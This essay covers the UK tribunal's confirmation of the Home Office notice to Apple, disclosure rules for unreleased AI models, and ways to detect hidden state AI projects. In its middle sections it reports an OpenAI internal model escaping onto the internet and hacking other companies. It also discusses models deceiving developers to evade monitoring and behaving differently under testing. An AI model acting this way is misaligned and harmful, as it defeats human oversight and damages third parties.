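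The Independent's *Home Office loses bid to keep Apple legal challenge private* quotes a Home Office spokesperson as saying that the department does not comment on operational matters, "including confirming or denying the existence of individual notices". By then, the public knew that Apple was suing the Home Secretary over her power to issue notices, and Apple had little apparent reason to sue unless it had received one.

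On 23 July the tribunal ordered the Home Office to agree assumed facts with Apple for a seven-day hearing in early 2026. It would also hear a case brought by Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals. The two groups wanted to argue first about whether the policy of neither confirming nor denying (NCND) still made sense. The judges refused because, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action on encryption* (2025), this would delay Apple's case. Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International called the policy "absurd" and complained of having to pretend that the order did not exist.

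That hearing never took place. On 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced on social media that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into Americans' data. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, which Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes as aimed at British users. Apple was now challenging an order that apparently no longer existed, and the tribunal dismissed its claim because of a "change of circumstances", without saying what had changed. Published accounts still disagree about when the new order was issued. *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, dates it to July.

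Apple brought a second claim in July 2026, and the tribunal told Liberty and Privacy International about it in August. Their case was due for a full hearing that December. At a preliminary hearing on 17 September, everyone agreed that December was no longer practical and that the first half of 2027 was more likely. The judges then had to decide how much of that hearing the public could attend, which depended on whether anyone could say publicly that Apple had been given a notice.

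### The tribunal confirms it

On 19 November 2026, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) ruled that they could confirm the notice, and did so. Keenan and Basri say no British court had ever publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

The September hearing had three parts. Everyone attended the open part. Privacy International and Liberty could not attend the private part, and neither they nor Apple could attend the closed part. Jason Beer, a barrister appointed by the tribunal, argued for the excluded parties. The judges accordingly wrote three judgments and published one.

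The Home Office told the tribunal that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" the notice. It said it had investigated the newspaper stories and identified no government source, but it gave no details. The judges didn't believe the policy had been consistent. The Financial Times had quoted "two senior British officials" on the dispute with Washington, and The Times had cited Home Office sources. The tribunal inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised these briefings. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" about the notice. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also remarked that Google's chatbot would give the answer.

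Just before the hearing, Senator Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson wrote to the tribunal. They said the British government had let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staffs on the matter, but had forbidden the company to discuss the details with Congress. The judges counted the permission to brief officials as another clear departure from the NCND policy.

The judges only inferred that somebody had authorised the press briefings, but this was the more likely explanation on the evidence they had. Officials do sometimes leak without permission, and an honest inquiry can fail to find them. However, only the Home Office could have shown that this had happened, and it gave the tribunal a conclusion without showing how it had reached it.

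Another gap in the evidence may matter more for later cases. In early 2025 the Home Office predicted that naming Apple would damage national security, but the tribunal named Apple anyway. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) points out that seventeen months later the Home Office produced no assessment that any damage had followed. Some harm of this kind would be hard to detect, since criminals who stop using iCloud don't disclose their reasons. Still, courts seldom get to check such a prediction, and the Home Office offered no evidence that this one had come true.

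The judges repeated that courts should usually accept the executive's assessment of national security. But they relied on a 2025 High Court decision that this deference depends on confidence in how officials prepared the assessment. That decision, known as the *Beth* case, concerned an agent of the Security Service (MI5). MI5 had told several courts that it had always refused to confirm or deny the man's role, but one of its officers had told a BBC reporter that the man was an agent. Since that decision, a government that relies on "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) has had to tell the court about any arguable departure from it, and whether anyone authorised the departure.

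Nine months before the tribunal's decision, the Home Secretary had won a case about the same notice, or its predecessor. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), Britain's information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), upheld a refusal to confirm or deny in response to a request for information about the notice that Apple had reportedly received. The two results are compatible because the tribunal had to consider whether confirmation would be harmful, while the regulator relied on an exemption for information relating to the security bodies, such as MI5 and GCHQ, that applies whether or not disclosure would do any harm.

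| Secret | Who had disclosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's contacts with the NSA (2012) | Newspapers | The NSA could refuse to confirm or deny |
| CIA records about drone strikes (2013) | The president, his adviser and the CIA's director | The CIA had to admit that it had records |
| A CIA prison in Poland (2022) | A European court, a former Polish president and the press | The government could withhold confirmation |
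| CIA control of a Guantánamo camp (2024) | A Senate committee | The CIA could refuse to confirm or deny |
| The notice to Apple (2026) | Unnamed British officials and named American ones | The tribunal confirmed it |

Apple would probably have lost under the American test. Gabbard and President Donald Trump had talked about the notice publicly, but neither could acknowledge anything on Britain's behalf. The British officials who talked to reporters did so anonymously, so there was no official, documented disclosure. The British judges asked who had approved the briefings. That is harder to establish, but it is a better indication of whether a government is keeping its own secret. It also removes the advantage a government gains by briefing a newspaper and then pleading that it can neither confirm nor deny the information.

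### The case for silence about a known fact

The lawyers for Privacy International and Liberty called the government's position "farcical". That would be fair if ministers were claiming that nobody knew about the notice, but defenders of "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) usually argue that official confirmation does harm of its own. They give several reasons, some stronger than others.

The most familiar argument for "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) is the need for uniform answers. Andrew Scurry, a Home Office witness, told the tribunal that NCND "is only effective when it is maintained consistently" (Rebel News, *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide its secret Apple*, 2026). That argument is weak coming from a department whose own senior people had been talking to the Financial Times. The ruling also did not oblige the Home Office to answer questions about any other company,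 so criminals learn nothing new from it about rival storage services.

The government also argued that confirmation would give "material assistance to hostile actors". How much it would help them depends on how sure they already are. For example, a criminal gang might be 95 per cent sure from press reports that Apple has a notice (the figures here are invented). Confirmation would change what the gang does only if it was willing to use iCloud at 95 per cent but not at 100, which is probably true of few gangs. If one vague story had left the gang only 40 per cent sure, confirmation might well make it stop using iCloud. The argument therefore gets weaker as more becomes public, and a great deal was public by November 2026. Details of what the notice requires Apple to do would be far more useful to a criminal, and the judges have not published them.

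Keeping promises to other countries, as in Zubaydah's case, and protecting informers are better reasons for refusing to confirm a known secret. If a government confirms that someone already exposed was its agent, future recruits may doubt that it will protect them. Neither reason helped the Home Office much, because its notice to Apple did not involve an informer and the foreign government most concerned was discussing the notice on social media.

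Governments add that judges see only one case at a time, while an intelligence service may know how a fact fits with others that a hostile state already has. This is a reason for caution even when the fact seems trivial. British courts also defer to ministers because ministers, unlike judges, answer to voters for the country's safety. That reasoning is odd when the government will "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND), because voters can't hold a minister responsible for a notice if she won't say whether she issued it.

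A last argument is that if publicity alone were enough to require an official answer, a hostile government, or anyone with a grudge, could force one by getting a story into enough newspapers. Guesses would work as well as real leaks, since ministers would have to confirm the true ones and deny the rest. This is a serious objection to a rule that known facts can't be secrets, but the Apple ruling doesn't set such a rule. Although the judges thought that confirmation would now do little if any damage, the authorised briefings were central to their reasoning, so a department that had kept quiet would have had a much stronger case.

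After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had been helping the police and intelligence agencies "for several years, in accordance with the law". The statement, reported in The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*, didn't mention a notice.

### What assumed facts cannot settle

When a court can rule in public on assumed facts, it matters little on a pure question of law whether anyone confirms the real ones. For example, whether the 2016 Act lets the Home Secretary regulate the security a company offers its customers doesn't depend on what she has told Apple to do.

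Other questions do depend on the facts of the notice. British surveillance powers have to be necessary and proportionate, and a judge can't assess that without knowing how many people a notice affects, what safeguards it contains and whether the police could have got the same evidence another way. The answer could differ between a notice that covers every iCloud user in the world and one that covers users in Britain. If the parties had argued about the worldwide notice in early 2026, after the Home Office had replaced it with the British one, the court would have ruled publicly on an order that was no longer in force.

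The July 2025 order directed the Home Office to agree the assumed facts with Apple, which knows what its notice says and can object if the agreed version is misleading. Liberty and Privacy International don't know what the notice says. Campaigners can propose the worst case they can imagine, but if the government loses on that hypothetical, it may reply that it has never done anything of the kind, or say nothing.

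The public can also easily misread the result. In August 2025, a document from the case surfaced that described an order reaching iCloud customers anywhere in the world. Computer Weekly ran a headline that month announcing that court documents "confirm" worldwide access, and the timeline in its *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* repeats it. But under the July order the parties were supposed to be arguing from assumptions, so the document did not confirm that access. Readers may understandably miss the difference when the lawyers describe the supposed order in detail.

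A hypothetical ruling also doesn't help people decide what to do. An Apple customer in Britain, for example, wants to know whether the company can read her files or will soon be required to have that ability. A ruling that such a requirement would be lawful, if the Home Secretary had imposed it, is not much use to the customer. She now knows that there is a notice, but not whether it has changed anything on her phone.

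The 2027 hearing will rely less on assumption than anyone expected in 2025. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and Stanciuc reports that the tribunal can hear the first two entirely in public. These are whether a notice can require help with interception outside the United Kingdom, and the question about regulating customers' security. The judges have put off deciding how much of the notice's content anyone may reveal. Liberty and Privacy International, which have never seen the notice, will have to leave the room again while the tribunal hears whatever stays secret, and Beer or someone like him will argue on their behalf.

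## Unreleased AI models and the rules for disclosing them

British law forbids Apple to discuss its notice without permission, whereas AI companies are mostly free to describe their unreleased models but usually say little before a launch. Some of these models are already in use. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not the model has been released publicly. Outsiders have good reason to think that the leading companies use stronger models internally than they sell, but they can seldom tell how much stronger.

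### What outsiders can infer

After training a model, a company tests it with its own staff and a few customers before selling it, so its best model isn't public for weeks or months. This delay would exist even if nobody wanted to hide anything.

Companies and their employees also provide more specific evidence. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter claiming that those companies were close to fully automating AI research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that the letter didn't justify this claim, but finds some support for it elsewhere. For example, Anthropic has announced that its models beat human researchers at speeding up AI training, given the same amount of time. OpenAI disclosed that a model it was using internally had got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. This disclosure also confirmed that OpenAI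 had such a model.

AI companies want investors and customers to believe that something better is coming, so their impressive hints about unreleased models may be partly advertising, which makes the hints less reliable as evidence.

AI companies only partly fit the pattern of an unacknowledged capability. Israeli officials have given the same non-answer about nuclear weapons for sixty years. An AI company usually stays silent about an unreleased model, but it seldom denies having one and may gain from confirming it. It is often closer to a government that admits having nuclear weapons but won't say how many.

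### Claude Mythos, from leak to release

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them, because its publishing software made uploads public by default (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). One file was a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which was the company's most powerful by far and well ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities. Another file described a retreat where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

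Two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, reviewed the material. They could check where the files were and that the draft looked like a planned launch, with headings and a publication date, but they couldn't check any of its claims about the model.

Anthropic officially confirmed the model's existence the same day, 26 March. A spokesperson called it "a step change" and said that early-access customers were testing it. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson mentioned "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity but did not repeat the draft's claim about being ahead of every other model.

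In April Anthropic officially announced Mythos and restricted access to it through Project Glasswing, which let cybersecurity professionals use the model to strengthen their defences. Selected organisations could then test the company's claims on their own code, while everyone else had to rely on reports from those organisations and Anthropic.

On 9 June, 75 days after the leak, Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public and gave a more restricted one, Mythos 5, to vetted partners. Anyone could now pay to test Fable 5 on programming or office work. But Anthropic blocks its answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and an older model usually answers instead (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The public therefore still couldn't test the hacking ability that had made Anthropic hold Mythos back. This is hard to avoid,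 because people who can test a model's hacking skills can also use them.

Restricting access to a model can give rivals a reason to steal it. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April that China couldn't try Mythos and would have to steal it to find out what it could do. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) adds that companies such as Anthropic also hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, which makes them more attractive targets.

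Releasing a model creates a different risk, that competitors will train copies on its answers, as American developers accuse Chinese ones of doing. Lohn also describes China's incentives as mixed, because China blocks American AI services and promotes its own chips. His argument is strongest for an intelligence service that needs to know what Mythos can break into. A Chinese company that wants a cheap, adequate product has less reason to steal Mythos.

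### What companies have to report

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on *frontier models*, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The White House has also obtained voluntary commitments, and the European Union has a code of practice linked to its AI Act.

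| Rule | Is internal use covered? | Who hears, and when | What stays confidential | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Office of Emergency Services: risk summaries every three months, incidents within 15 days | Risk summaries and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | An office in the Department of Financial Services: summaries every three months, incidents within 72 hours | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
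| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Yes, with a yearly audit | The emergency management agency: summaries every three months, incidents within 72 hours | The same, plus the unredacted audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Mostly not, if use is purely internal | The EU's AI Office, by the time of release | The full risk report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
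| White House accord, signed September 2026 | Yes, during training | An outside auditor and a board committee | The accord requires no publication | None |

Under all three state laws, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Companies must publish a report on each new model when they deploy it, so a company that only uses a model internally doesn't have to publish one. Anthropic's trial with early customers in March might also have been exempt, if its main purpose was evaluation.

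Under California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides to use a model extensively inside the company and how it manages the *catastrophic risk* of doing so. A catastrophic risk is a material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model escapes control. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

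The definition of a reportable incident leaves a large gap in what developers must disclose. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose its hacking incident.

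California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A large company can therefore say nothing about a model, but it could be fined if it falsely says its models pose no such risk. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a company doing secret government work might not have to tell California about it.

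New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

New York's law gives the regulator more control over information than California's does. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), any schedule other than three months needs the regulator's agreement, and the regulator may share the summaries with other government bodies. California's clause on sharing reports with other officials covers incident and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention these summaries.

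Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028 the auditors can see unredacted documents, though the company may require them to read on its premises without taking notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the company to publish a redacted copy of the audit and send officials the same version. The auditors check whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework, but don't have to measure how capable its models are. Like nuclear inspectors checking a declared list, they can examine what the company did with the models it discloses, but may not learn of one it leaves out.

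The EU's code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A company that plans to sell a model there must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations, which can be well before release. A company that never plans to sell the model has much less to report.

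OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. They agreed to monitor their models during training as well as deployment, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. They are due to hire the auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

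President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different checks.

### Employees who want to report

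An employee may be the first person able to warn officials about a dangerous internal model. California protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

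Other employees keep their general right under state law to report violations. But an engineer who notices that models are improving very quickly may not have seen a violation, and the AI law doesn't list journalists among the people a covered employee may tell. Illinois has similar protections. The section list of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no entry on whistleblowers. A federal bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report security flaws, illegal conduct or dangers to the public.

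People might not believe even a protected whistleblower. They have heard many exaggerated claims about AI, so they would probably want to see logs or internal messages, which companies guard closely.

### Could a company hide a rapid advance?

If AI systems did most of the research needed to build better AI systems, a company's internal models could improve very fast, and the usual delay before release would leave a much larger gap between them and its public models. In a hypothetical example, a company uses each model internally for three months before selling it. If some measure of ability doubles every six months, the internal model is about 1.4 times as able as the public one. If it doubles every month, the internal model is eight times as able.

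A company might keep such an advance secret because news of it could attract thieves, make rivals work harder, or lead the government to slow the work down or take it over. A government might also prefer secrecy if it thought the advance offered a military advantage.

If AI systems replaced most of a company's researchers, perhaps only 20 people would need to know about an unreleased model instead of 1,000. That would weaken the most common objection to the idea that a company could keep such a model secret, which is that too many people would know. A company can monitor AI workers constantly, erase their memories and prevent them from talking to outsiders. It could also assign other employees to separate projects, so that few of them saw the whole effort.

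That reply depends on the AI workers staying where the company puts them. OpenAI's internal model didn't stay put, and the companies it hacked had a chance to notice. Twenty people who know something alarming may also be more likely to talk than the average employee.

Another objection is that companies need customers and investors. A company that hid its best model would give up revenue, and rivals with better public products could take its customers. It could still sell a weaker model and show the stronger one privately to a few investors. But an advance that cost tens of billions of dollars would need many investors, and any of them could leak the secret.

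Foreign spies might also find out, but they don't usually publish what they learn. Soviet intelligence, for example, knew about the Manhattan Project when nearly all of Congress did not. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the company could have built them before the advance began, and they look much the same from outside whether they serve customers or run AI systems that do research. An analyst could look for more computing capacity than the public products seem to need, but would have to know how much computing each customer uses.

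Outsiders don't yet agree on whether automation is speeding up AI progress. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026. Independent testers can measure only the models they can access, so they might notice an internal advance late.

A company would probably struggle to hide a rapid advance completely for years. It seems much more plausible that, for a few months, outsiders would have good reason to suspect the advance but no way to measure it, and a few months might be long enough to matter.

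### Telling the public or only the government

California's legislature said the reports should be confidential because making them public could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of unpatched software flaws or of how a company guards its models. Companies may also write more frankly to a regulator if their competitors can't read the reports.

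Confidential reports are useful only if the officials who receive them understand them and can act on them. The Institute for Progress thinks the US government lacks the institutions to keep up with AI. Officials who can't show a report to outside experts may miss what those experts would notice, as NIST did with Dual EC. They may also get used to hearing only the company's side, as some members of Congress seem to have done with the NSA.

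Sometimes the public can't see how oversight works either. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked him to publish the confidential framework for those reviews.

The Institute for Progress generally favours publication, with the most sensitive details going only to the government. It wants companies to publish how their internal models compare with their public ones, and argues that competitors in the United States and China probably already know the general facts about AI progress. But it would leave this comparison voluntary and require companies to disclose only information about risk management. This weakens the proposal, because a company with a large lead to hide would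 be the least likely to publish the comparison.

Congress could require every large developer to publish the comparison on fixed dates, whether or not anything had changed, so that the timing would reveal nothing. Rivals would then have a little less need to steal a model just to learn how good it was. The scores might still show thieves which models are worth stealing, so companies would have to leave out results on dangerous skills such as hacking.

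A narrower federal bill, the pending AI Incident Reporting Act, would require companies to report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This would cover the beginning of a rapid advance better than the state laws do, provided the company recognised and honestly reported it.

Officials may also struggle to tell which companies the rules cover. From 2027 California must review its definitions every year and consider whether anyone besides the developer could verify that they apply. This is difficult to verify for an unreleased model because outsiders seldom know how much computing power the developer used to train it.

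## Hidden state AI projects: detection and deterrence

California can fine an AI developer for lying about catastrophic risk, but no government can do the same to another country. American officials who suspect China of running a secret AI project, or Chinese officials who suspect the same of the United States, have to rely on what they can observe. No treaty limits how far either country may develop AI, so neither has had to declare anything for inspectors to check.

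An AI project needs chips, electricity, buildings and staff, all of which leave traces. It also needs algorithms, the methods for training and running a model, and it produces a model with certain abilities. A spy might copy an algorithm or try out a model, but a satellite can't photograph either. Most published work on detection is therefore about chips.

### Counting chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Analysts can therefore estimate how many chips exist and then look for the buyers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million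 to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But that limit holds only if the traced chips are being used for what their owners bought them for. A government could take over part of a known company's capacity, and the chips would still be listed under the company's name. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, had located the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the chips.

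### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the combined computing capacity of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The central estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's.

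Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. One starts where chips leave legitimate supply chains. The researchers added up cases from indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 units, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. The last adjustment matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that 150,000 of the alleged units reached China. The true total would be about 190,000 if investigators notice 80 per cent of smuggling, but 1.5 million if they notice 10 per cent. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

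The other method starts with sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Researchers multiply the number of vendors by the chips each one sells, then add sales that bypass vendors. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,500 chips each would sell 112,500 a year. If vendors handle 82 per cent of the trade, the total is about 137,000. Vendors have to be visible to customers, so reporters can find them too, but nobody knows how much a typical one sells. Epoch AI's range for a typical vendor in 2024 was about 200 to 12,000 chips.

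The first method gives a central estimate of about 530,000 units and the second about 700,000. Their closeness is some reassurance, but both rely partly on the same news stories, and some of the same chips may appear in each. Epoch AI averaged the two, which probably made the final range narrower than the evidence justifies. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are broadly similar, but they aren't independent confirmation either, because ChinaTalk started from the Center's figures and Epoch AI used part of the Center's method.

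Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. American prosecutors have since accused employees of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of these servers through another company. They allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Huang may well have been describing what he knew at the time. Prosecutors say that most of the servers went to China, but they give details of arrival for only about a fifth of them by value.

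The case against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, but Epoch AI considers it possible that none are.

Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary data centres whose owners want to hide the purchase from Washington, not from Beijing, so smuggling is not necessarily evidence of a hidden state project. But smuggling and renting chips abroad both make it harder to judge what China can do from what it has legally bought. Epoch AI's figures leave out chips in other countries that Chinese customers use remotely, which American rules generally allowed when Epoch published the figures. The US Commerce Department has since restricted access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, according to TechRadar's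 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### How large a hidden data centre could be

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | High |
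| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Very low |

Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but millions of customers use 100 kilowatts.

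The 10-megawatt limit is less firm than it appears in the table, because it rests on one public study. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

A government that wanted to hide a site would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in July 2026 that between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing could be diverted without leaving unambiguous evidence. That would have been roughly 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million.

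For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI, a leading American developer, had a capacity of around 660,000 units at that time. A hidden project at the top of the AI Futures Project's range would have had nearly half as much. One at the bottom would have had about a thirtieth, too little to compete in training the largest models but plenty for research.

### What a chip count can't reveal

Research on algorithms can require very little computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

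However, developers find that many ideas that work at a small scale fail at a large one, and some of the most important advances help only in large training runs. A secret laboratory could therefore find promising ideas with little risk of detection, but it would need more chips, and run a greater risk, to learn which of them work at a large scale.

Analysts could also track AI researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice when a group of them changes jobs or stops publishing. Georgy Flyorov similarly inferred from missing physics papers that the American bomb project existed. Missing papers are a weaker clue now, because many AI researchers work for companies that publish little. Tracking researchers will also reveal less as AI systems do more of the research, since a state can copy an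 AI researcher without recruiting anyone.

It is even harder for outsiders to establish what a finished model can do. Testers need access to it, which the owner of a secret model won't give them. Even if they get access, the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Researchers also can't predict very precisely what abilities a given amount of computing will produce. Scher concludes that surprisingly good test results could justify an investigation into banned research but couldn't prove that any had taken place.

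### From suspicion to proof

Suppose the United States and China had agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, and American analysts then noticed that 50,000 chips were missing. To prove a violation, they would have to show that the chips had reached China, that they were all in one place, that the government controlled them, that it was using them to train a model, and that the run was above the limit. An analyst who was 80 per cent sure of each step, given the ones before it, would be only 33 per cent sure of all five (0.8⁵).

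Each step could have an innocent explanation. A dozen companies might have bought the chips, or one company might be using them to answer customers' questions. More evidence of the same kind is of limited help. Better satellite pictures, for example, would strengthen the claim that the chips are in one building, but they wouldn't show what the chips are computing.

A government may also be certain that a hidden project exists but unable to publish its evidence. Releasing proof from an informer or an intercepted message could expose the source, but while the proof stays secret, the accused state can deny everything. Other governments would then have to decide whom to believe, and after the Iraq war, many would not take American intelligence on trust.

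An agreement could narrow the gap by giving inspectors access to suspected sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host can't refuse. But as Scher notes, no state has ever used that right. If an inspection finds nothing, the government that demanded it has made a public accusation it can't support, and it may have revealed to the other side which clues it relies on.

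### Layers of verification

Researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight sets of proposals. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on research alone. All three want to know how governments could enforce limits on dangerous AI, so they have reason to look hard for workable methods, but they acknowledge that gaps remain.

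| Layer | What inspectors would do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Follow each new chip from the factory to an approved data centre | Chips already in private hands |
| Declared data centres | Visit, install sealed cameras and measure power and network traffic | Data centres that nobody declared |
| Declared training runs | Repeat the work to see whether it matches the declaration, and review the code | Runs on hidden chips |
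| Research organisations | Station auditors there and screen code for banned work | Small groups working in secret |
| Hidden projects | Use satellites, intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers and surprise inspections | Small or well-hidden sites |

The chip supply is probably the easiest to control, because so few factories are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could track every new chip with today's methods, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They are also fairly confident about declared data centres, since inspectors could ultimately have the power switched off. But they leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those omissions are large, because a system that works technically is no use if one side won't let the other's inspectors in.

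Hidden sites are the main weakness of verification, and the problem gets worse as algorithms improve. If developers needed half as much computing each year for the same result (an invented rate), a dangerous project that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take 12,500 in three years. The site it needs would shrink from one that is difficult to hide to one near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. As with nuclear inspections, a system that can't find undeclared sites can check only the sites each state declares.

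The layers can partly compensate for one another. A secret laboratory that discovers a better training method still needs a large cluster to exploit it, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors reviewing code there could look for methods that nobody has published or declared. The laboratory could avoid the inspectors only by training its model on hidden chips, which would make the laboratory larger and easier to find.

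Scher thinks intelligence agencies and whistleblowers are the most promising ways to find the laboratory itself. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, because an engineer who reports on an authoritarian government needs safety more than money.

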